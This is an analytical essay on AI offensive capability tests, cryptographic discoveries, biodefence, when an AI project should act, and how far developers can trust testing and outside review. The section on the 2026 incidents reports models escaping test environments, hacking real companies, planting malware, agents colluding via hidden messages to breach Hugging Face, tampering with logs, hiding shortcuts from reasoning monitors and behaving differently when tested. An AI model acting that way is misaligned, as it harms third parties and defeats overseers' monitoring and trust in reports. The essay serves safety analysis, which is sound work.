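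OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

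The test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- No human or AI defenders were watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A Windows feature that protects passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start.
- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today.

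Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI thinks the models can do more than they showed, because it did not test them with larger budgets or human guidance.

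A test on real software and hardware supports the same conclusion but shows more of the limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "elite" class.

The most important gap in AISI's tests is the lack of defenders. An attacker in a real network has to go unnoticed for hours, while a defender knows what normal traffic looks like and could have an AI watch for anything unusual. If the defender detected a 15-hour attack within the first hour, it could cut off the affected machines long before the attack finished. AISI has not yet tested an AI attacker against an AI defender, so these results don't show which would win. The NCSC advised organisations to repair flaws within hours, but Glasswing's maintainers needed two weeks to repair a serious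 one.

Most attackers cannot use the Astra models the way AISI did, because the public versions have safeguards, but they could remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, a downloadable model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra will appear between April and July 2027. Before then, organisations can disconnect old systems and rehearse their response to a break-in without knowing every flaw in advance.

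### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Websites, banks and messaging services rely on cryptography whose security rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a fast way to solve one, even software without bugs may not be safe. The only remedy is to replace the affected cryptography everywhere it is used. Engineers have already begun one such replacement, moving to post-quantum cryptography because a large quantum computer could break many older methods.

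In July 2026, a head start for defenders worked almost perfectly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview helped researchers find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The discovery cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. No production system used it, so no user had to change anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was choosing new ones.

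On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the post-quantum standards. One gives a method that would let a quantum computer solve some lattice problems faster, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic had already shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. A group of more than 20 cryptographers concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards, and advised everyone to keep moving to them. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blames the alarm mainly on breathless speculation before publication. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* records that some mathematicians instead blamed Anthropic's weeks of secrecy.

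On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic reported a more serious discovery. They said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet, while testing unreleased models. According to their statement, which OpenAI published, the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are keeping their methods and the dates of discovery secret. They had expected to replace their own cryptography in several years, but now plan to do so by the end of the first half of 2027.

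The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications, had asked both companies to go further and suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report that AFP summarised in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency asked them to confine such work to small teams that coordinate closely with it. The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

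Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that cryptography becomes stronger when people try to break it, and that discoveries will not stay within one country or a few laboratories. She does favour careful disclosure. The companies cited the article in their defence and added that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway.

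Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports Goldwasser's case for continuing, because a third could probably do the same. But that case is stronger before a discovery than after it. Defenders can start replacing a method as soon as they know it is weak, while an attacker needs to know how to break it. Once the companies had learned enough to warn everyone, more work on the attack would help defenders less and give a thief more to steal. Looking for weaknesses in the replacements is still worthwhile, because if another one is weak, as HAWK was, it would be better to find out early.

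Even a careful warning reveals information that could help an attacker. On 2 December US security agencies called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and the next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used older method. A rival with a strong model could take that as a hint about where to search, whether or not P-256 is affected. Replacing the older method also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded, which an attacker could decrypt years later.

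### Why biology is harder to defend

Vaccines take much longer to deploy than software patches. A company can copy a patch for almost nothing and send it to a billion devices overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested on people, manufactured, kept cold and injected into each person. The virus spreads without any of these steps, because infected people make more of it and pass it on.

Little of the delay in deploying a vaccine comes from designing it, as COVID-19 showed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. But nobody outside a trial received a Western manufacturer's COVID-19 vaccine until that December, 11 months later. Better AI could have saved at most a few days of design work. It might have shortened the trials and helped factories expand, but a fast takeoff speeds up such physical work least.

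In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but even that could be too slow. If infections doubled every three days from a single case, they would reach 8.6 billion after 99 days, more than the world's population. A real outbreak would slow as people stayed at home and survivors became immune, but much of the harm would come before the first dose.

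Defences that work even when nobody knows which virus is spreading are therefore more promising. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of those infections make the outbreak shrink. Good masks, filtered air and ultraviolet light that kills germs all help. Monitoring sewage can reveal an outbreak earlier, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply the parts of a dangerous virus. AI could improve each of these, but people still have to build and install them.

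### When a head start is enough

A head start protects people if defenders can finish the whole repair before attackers catch up, and if the attacks that still succeed do limited damage. Firefox met the first condition, and HAWK met both. Most open-source software currently fails the first because of the queue. The second usually holds, since one successful break-in harms one organisation, which can restore its data from backups. It doesn't hold when attackers can use the same flaw against very many systems at once, as they could with a broken cryptographic method.

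The second condition matters more as the number of attackers grows. If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts and people make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A society can tolerate that risk for theft from companies, but not for an engineered virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, as nuclear bombs might have done if physics had allowed anyone to make one at home from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology such devastation becomes almost certain, unless governments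 become far better at preventing dangerous acts and solving problems together.

Nobody knows whether AI will bring a black ball within reach. If it does, a head start would help only with prevention, such as keeping dangerous biological skills out of public models and screening every DNA order. Controls on models protect people only until someone releases an equally capable model without them, which may take less than a year given current gaps between models. Filtering the air in the world's schools, hospitals and offices would take much longer, but it needs no advance in AI, so governments could begin before any project has a lead.

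## How sure of its AI must a project be before it acts?

Every protective use begins with a project switching on an AI that could itself cause a catastrophe. How sure the project must be of that AI depends on how much danger the world faces otherwise. Three probabilities describe the choice:

- a is the chance that using the AI causes a catastrophe.
- q is the chance that a catastrophe still follows after a successful use.
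- w is the chance of a catastrophe if the project waits.

So a measures action risk and w measures inaction risk. If the project acts, a catastrophe can come from its own AI, with probability a, or later from some other cause, with probability (1 − a)q. Acting is better than waiting when:

a + (1 − a)q < w

Suppose a is 0.1 and q is 0.2. The left side is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the project should act if w is 0.4 and wait if w is 0.25.

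### What the answer depends on

Solving for a gives the largest action risk a project should accept, (w − q)/(1 − q):

| Risk if the project waits (w) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17% | 6% | Never act |
| 0.4 | 33% | 25% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 50% | 43% |

A project that expects disaster unless it acts can therefore justify using an AI it barely trusts. If w is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the project could accept a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe itself. A project with a lower opinion of its rivals also needs less evidence that its own AI is safe.

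That would be reasonable if projects could measure w, but w is a forecast of what rivals will build, how careful they will be and whether any government will stop them. The two researchers who studied the fictional company Magma differed by 31 percentage points on its chance of avoiding a catastrophe. An error that large in w would outweigh almost anything a few more weeks of testing could reveal about a. Estimating q is no easier, because a project that secures the world's software would still leave people exposed to engineered viruses, later AI models and seizures of power. Testing can at least provide some evidence about a, although a also includes the chance that someone steals or misuses the AI.

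A project can also delay acting for a limited time. Suppose three months of extra tests and repairs would halve a to 0.05, lowering the risk of acting from 0.28 to 0.24. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that someone else causes a catastrophe in those three months is below about 5%.

The project could also seek a joint slowdown. Suppose a slowdown would reduce the risk to 0.15, but if talks failed, the project would lose its lead and face a w of 0.4. Seeking the slowdown is then better than acting at once if the talks have at least a 48% chance of success. If the project could still act after the talks failed, quick talks would be worth trying even with a small chance of success.

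Nobody knows how likely a slowdown in AI development is. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). President Trump had rejected limits the week before, citing the US lead over China. A project can make a slowdown more likely with its own test results. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) proposes that a company that finds a major threat of misalignment should use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. This evidence is also useful to others if the company publishes it.

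### Gambling as a last resort

Karnofsky's last-resort gamble fits the same calculation. Magma's best AI has a real chance of causing a global catastrophe, but careless rivals are about to deploy systems that are more likely to cause one. If a is 0.3, q is 0.2 and w is 0.6, acting carries a total risk of 44%. That is 16 percentage points lower than the risk of not acting, even though Magma has a 30% chance of causing the disaster it wants to prevent.

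Karnofsky still wants a high bar for such a gamble, because anyone in this position may be biased toward thinking the world is better off if they act first.

Small biases can change the decision. Suppose the true values are 0.15 for a, 0.2 for q and 0.3 for w. Acting then carries a risk of 0.32, compared with 0.3 for waiting, so the project should wait. But if its leaders slightly underestimate the danger from their own AI, setting a at 0.1, and slightly overestimate the danger from their rivals, setting w at 0.35, acting seems 7 points safer than waiting, with a risk of 0.28. Requiring an apparent benefit of more than 10 points would have prevented this mistake, but it would also have prevented some correct decisions to act.

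Rivals can make the same mistake about each other. If two projects each rush to act first, and each AI has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 28%.

### When several projects could act

Even projects with no bias at all will act too often if there are several of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a number of well-meaning groups, each able to do something that affects everyone. Each group estimates the value of the act independently, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The act therefore happens whenever the most optimistic group favours it, whatever the others think. If N groups each have a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

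1 − (1 − p)^N

If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 20 projects, it is about 88%. A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on one and told his colleagues, which Bostrom et al. say started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project because he had come to believe that he had overestimated the German threat, which means his estimate of w had been too high.

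The 41% chance applies if the projects' errors are independent. If all five had the same evidence and reasoned identically, the chance would be 10%. But real projects keep their evidence secret from one another, so their errors are probably closer to independent than they would be if the projects shared it.

One remedy Bostrom and colleagues discuss is for groups to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time, and for an AI project it could mean showing rivals how capable its model is. The groups may also still disagree after seeing the same facts.

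A group that cannot talk to the others can instead imagine that they have all considered the act and declined, then ask whether it still looks worthwhile. In one version of the model, a group should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 times the typical error in such estimates when there are two groups, or more than the typical error when there are four. This lets the group keep its plans secret, but it must know roughly how many others could act, and people are not good at this kind of reasoning.

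The last remedy is for groups to follow a collective decision even if they disagree with it. They could obey existing laws, hold a vote, or at least act only if they expect they would win a vote. If the five projects followed a majority vote, a harmful act would go ahead only if three or more of them misjudged it, and the probability of that is under 1%.

Requiring a majority would also block some good acts. Suppose an act would help, but is so hard to assess that each project has only a 60% chance of recognising this. If any project may act alone, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. Under majority rule, the chance that the act goes ahead falls to 68%. In a fast takeoff, blocking a good act could be as disastrous as allowing a bad one, and the leading project might lose its lead before a vote is finished.

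It is also unclear who should vote. Counting only groups able to act leaves out those that could have built the same ability but judged it too dangerous, which among AI projects would be the most cautious ones. National laws have a similar weakness, since the country that has the most favorable view of the act is the most likely to permit it.

The curse also applies to joint restraint. If a slowdown needs all five projects to take part, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses and prevents the slowdown.

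Critics think the unilateralist's curse is overstated. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought this wrong. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that groups largely escape the curse if they allow for their own fallibility, much as they would if they imagined the other groups declining to act. Projects therefore have a good reason to allow for their own fallibility, but the argument gives no reason to assume that they already do. The historical record is also a poor guide here, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

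### What the 2026 incidents revealed about testing

Whoever decides, a project needs evidence that *a* is low, and most of that evidence comes from tests before release. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers during such tests.

On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported three cases of Claude models attacking real systems during tests of their hacking skills. It later found a fourth. An outside firm had built the tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake left a connection open. Anthropic initially thought the models had attacked the real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise, as the models had written in their reasoning.

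In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that its models had dismissed strong evidence that their surroundings were real, and had taken reckless steps to finish their tasks. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

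Tests before release had not shown misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A quick look through the records would probably not have helped either. The first three incidents involved six runs, which Anthropic found by searching about 141,000 records. Someone reading 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six.

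Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took such actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to real systems.

A connection left open by mistake is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

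The incident at OpenAI was larger and involved about 1,200 agents, as Chan and colleagues note. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were meant to work separately on hard cybersecurity problems without internet access. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and together they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and also got into OpenAI's systems.

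The agents were looking for ways to pass their tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another came from this group. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going for days because they wrongly believed the grading was stricter. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated because it thought the action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed how agents influence each other.

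OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and using the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related failure in July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI was not running its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, at significant cost, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. So a project can slow down by itself after a scare, though this would be harder in a fast takeoff.

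Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with logs. If an agent succeeded, its developers could no longer rely on their own records to estimate *a*.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but the public learned of it only in September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed such a lapse. Google did not consider the incidents misalignment because the model stopped each time it realised that the systems were real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Stopping is a good sign, but three cases are too few to show that the model stops reliably. A model that carried on in a third of such cases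 would still have about a 30% chance of stopping in all three. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it recognised a real target, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

Meta also reported a case, which it said involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor a sophisticated attack, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. The same outside firm, Irregular, had run tests linked to incidents at Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The four companies' tests may therefore share a weakness, even though the companies seem to provide independent evidence about AI safety.

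METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

### Can developers trust what a model writes?

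A model's written reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence about its motives, and developers can easily spoil it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved much more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

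Karnofsky described a more general form of this danger in 2022. If developers punish bad behaviour and trust a model once the behaviour stops, they may train it to misbehave only when it won't be caught. A project that wants reliable evidence about a must therefore keep some of its tests out of training, even if training on them would make the model look safer.

A model's honest reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

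Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, although the effect on its behaviour is unclear. In one case it decided against sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Good behaviour for that reason is weak evidence of how a model would behave if it thought nobody would publish the result.

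### What a safety case could establish

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. Nuclear plant operators write them for regulators. A safety case for an AI could argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, or that it would not try.

Inability is the easiest of these to test, but it is unlikely to hold for an AI powerful enough to do much protective work. The evidence for safeguards is more encouraging. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and controls of its public products. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But both companies were checking against incidents they had already studied, and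 a new kind of failure may be harder to catch.

A safety case must also show that its safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic in 1% of uses, a monitor misses 5% of attempts, and the barriers around the model fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the risk per use is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005%. If the reasoning that leads the model to attack also leads the monitor to allow it, as with Mythos 5, the monitor catches no attempts and the risk is 0.1%, 20 times as high.

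The argument that a model would not try is the hardest to support. Tests can show that it behaved well in the situations people thought of. If a model passes 300 independent tests, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, provided the tests resemble real use and the model does not treat them differently. The 2026 incidents give reason to doubt that tests resemble real use, and models' growing ability to recognise tests gives reason to doubt that they behave the same way in both. Anthropic calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem. The overall safety assessment before each handover to a new AI researcher would depend on the same uncertain evidence.

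Even a perfect safety case would cover only *a*. A project also has to justify its estimates of *q* and *w*, preferably to people who do not share its reasons for wanting to act. It should set its limit for *a* before a rival gets close, because its leaders will be most tempted to relax the limit then.

It is much easier to justify using an AI for one limited purpose than for every purpose. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when it makes sense to delegate decisions to an AI whose values differ from one's own. To delegate whatever decisions arise, people need near-perfect alignment, and they must trust the AI's beliefs so completely that, on learning it expects an option to be worth at least a certain amount, they would expect the same. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. For example, people use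 financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' knowledge is worth more to them than the fees.

Herrmann and colleagues also consider an AI's "reach", the range of actions it can take. More reach makes an AI more useful but brings it into situations nobody has assessed, as an unexpected internet connection did for the Claude models. A project can keep *a* low by limiting reach, for example by having its AI write software repairs on isolated machines and having people test each repair before release.

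A narrow use reduces the danger from others less, but it can still be the better choice. Suppose w is 0.4. A broad use with a at 0.1 and q at 0.2 has a total risk of 0.28, as before. A narrow use with a at 0.01 and q at 0.25 has a total risk of about 0.26. Starting with the narrow use also gives the project a record of how its AI behaves in real work, which can help it judge a broader use later if its rivals leave it enough time.

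## What makes a project fit to be trusted?

A project can have good evidence about its AI and still be unfit to use it. Its leaders might ignore the evidence, thieves might copy the weights, or whoever controls the AI might use it for themselves. MIRI's 2017 plan therefore required an "operationally adequate" project. Yudkowsky explained the term in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. MIRI staff lightly edited the document and published it in 2022.

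### Yudkowsky's six criteria

Yudkowsky describes levels for each criterion, from token to excellent, though he says he tends to divide projects into just two groups, adequate and not adequate.

| Criterion | Token effort | Adequate effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes aligning AI or wants an AGI in every household | Everyone in command, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
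| Research closure | Staff can avoid publishing a discovery, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and people learn only what their work requires |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders talk vaguely about democracy and shared benefits | Leaders commit to a long-run goal based on what humanity would want, and put avoiding harm before their own bright ideas |
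| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that AI won't automatically obey them, and hire people to work on it | A proven expert in alignment leads the technical work and can get whatever safety requires |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

A project needs trustworthy command so that an owner or board doesn't overrule the people who understand the danger. Yudkowsky's example is a board that suddenly decides to give the AI's code to the world. In an adequate project, the board would not object if the technical leaders had prepared to erase the disks in that event. A contract giving the alignment team control of the code is an improvement, but he doesn't think that is enough. Both the people with legal control and those with practical control have to be trustworthy.

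Closure stops researchers from giving ideas away through ordinary publication, and security stops outsiders from taking them. An adequate project would screen all its staff as governments do for security clearances and run its AGI in a guarded room with no outside connection. Yudkowsky also worries that a rival with leaked ideas could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour.

The common good criterion matters because Yudkowsky expects the first usable AGI to be too limited to defend itself against a superintelligence. Its operators would have to stop everyone else from building a superintelligence, so any later use of such powerful AI would need their permission. If their values were narrow or selfish, the damage could be permanent.

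An adequate project needs an alignment mindset because a project that sincerely cares about safety can still overlook a fundamental problem. It writes down every assumption its safety depends on and keeps checking that each is still true. It also needs resources, because a careful project that falls behind can't protect anyone.

Most of these qualities suffer when projects merge. Suppose projects A and B each have 500 employees, but only A has screened its staff. Suppose also that each unscreened employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the code to a foreign agency, and that screening reduces this to 1 in 10,000. The chance of a leak is about 5% for A and 39% for B. If they merge and everyone can see the code, the chance is 42%, so A has lost almost all the benefit of its screening. Screening B's staff before they got access would keep the chance below 10%.

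Resources are different because a merger combines two projects' chips and researchers, and it also removes a rival. Yudkowsky lists merging with Google's DeepMind as one way to get an adequate lead. For OpenAI, he instead suggested taking the researchers who could pass screening and founding a separate organisation with them.

Readers of the essay pointed out that clearances mostly filter out thrill-seekers and rule-breakers, and do little to show whether someone can keep a secret. One reader proposed testing this by offering an employee in one section a bonus for extracting restricted information from another section. Another reader noted that screening can't stop a researcher from resigning and taking what they have learned to a competitor.

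### What the criteria take for granted

Yudkowsky's thresholds follow from how he expects takeoff to go. He expects that for at least a year, the project will be unable to use its AGI safely for a pivotal act, but anyone who removed the safeguards could destroy the world with it. One leak during that year would probably be fatal. If defences could contain a stolen system, a leak would be damaging but survivable, and there would be less reason for extreme secrecy. The two-year lead is also far longer than the gaps of about six months between some of today's models, so anyone applying the thresholds strictly would have to reject every project.

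The case for strong security still holds even if parts of his picture are wrong, because a theft would at least end the project's lead. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that preventing theft requires SL5, the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to resist attacks by the most capable states.

Yudkowsky's criteria also rely on the judgement of very few people. He wrote that starting a project with an adequate alignment mindset essentially had to go through "trusting me or Nate Soares", though he would not rule out one led by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that people without the skill cannot tell who has it, just as a manager with no sense of design has trouble hiring a good designer. He also does not think anyone can write instructions that would let a brilliant but ordinarily cautious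 programmer succeed, because some of the ideas will turn out to be wrong and somebody has to notice before they cause a disaster.

This is a real problem, but relying on one expert doesn't solve it. By the time the essay appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their alignment research had failed. An outsider who can't recognise good judgement can't tell whether the trusted expert still has it. A project can reduce its dependence on any one person by paying rival teams to break its safety measures, since even a non-expert can see that a team has succeeded.

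Yudkowsky says least about legitimacy, or who gave the project the right to act for everyone. He would not want a project that answered to Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin or the UN Security Council. He argues against the appeal to democracy by imagining a future in which 99.9% of thinking beings have no rights because people on Earth once voted that digital minds were not people. He thinks defending that outcome on democratic grounds is self-defeating.

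One reader objected that the plan amounted to taking over the world and deciding afterwards what to do with it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that this was unlike any past conquest, because everyone would die unless somebody acted, and acting would leave more than enough for everyone. He said the operators could also use the time they gained to debate the next step with the rest of the world. He agreed that the moral hazards were serious whether a company or a government was in charge.

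These replies show that a vote can go badly wrong, but not that a handful of unelected people would choose better. Voters can reverse their own mistakes more easily than the project's. Legitimacy would also ease the fear among rivals that Critch warned about.

### Secrecy and accountability

An adequately closed project would tell outsiders very little, so they would have to trust that it was safe. One of Yudkowsky's readers warned that secrecy leads to groupthink, and that each additional person who knows what a project is doing might notice that it is about to do something stupid.

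Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, develops this objection in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects that, by default, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the newest systems were aligned. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would have a strong motive to believe that the risks they had already taken were small. If the AI turned out to be aligned, the same group would hold unprecedented power.

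Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy for fear that openness would intensify the race, but now thinks that rivals will race as hard as they can anyway and will learn most secrets by spying. The Manhattan Project, for example, hid its work from Congress more successfully than from Stalin. Kokotajlo proposes keeping the weights away from terrorists while opening up most of what outsiders need to judge the project:

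- The project publishes how capable its best internal models are.
- It keeps an up-to-date public safety case and invites comments.
- Employees can criticise the safety case in public without anyone vetting what they write.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to the internal models.

Kokotajlo accepts that this would let bad actors find some things out sooner, but he expects project leaders to exaggerate the harm. The harm is not always small, however. For example, the recent warning about weak cryptography gave attackers a hint even though the companies withheld the details.

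Each person who sees a project's most sensitive material adds to the chance of catching a flaw, but also to the chance of a leak. Suppose each outside reviewer has an independent 20% chance of finding a serious flaw that the project missed, and a 1% chance of leaking something important. Ten reviewers would find the flaw 89% of the time, with a 10% chance of a leak. Fifty would be almost certain to find it, but the chance of a leak would rise to 39%. A project could therefore show the sensitive material to a small group and let thousands of others test the model without seeing its weights or code. The small group must be varied, so that its members don't all miss the same flaw.

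METR has tried reading companies' confidential material and telling the public whether the published version leaves out anything important. In 2025 it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its models might commit sabotage, and said publicly that the redactions were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, with exceptions marked in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this themselves, but they can rely on METR, which has less to gain than the companies. The method is weaker when the redacted material is the main evidence, as it was in METR's October report on Anthropic.

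Outsiders have since gained much deeper access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six can't see customer data, legal advice or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow deletions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects secrets but leaves fewer colleagues to catch the team's mistakes.

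OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors show how details can weaken a check. One assessor, Apollo Research, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

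Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects to this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), because employees tell assessors what the assessors are missing. Von Arx adds that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company with so much say over access cannot be under independent investigation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the point holds for any developer, since assessors can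 report accurately on everything they saw and still miss the most important problem.

Outside checkers also create security risks. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Checkers who hold the secrets of several AI companies need security as good as the companies' own.

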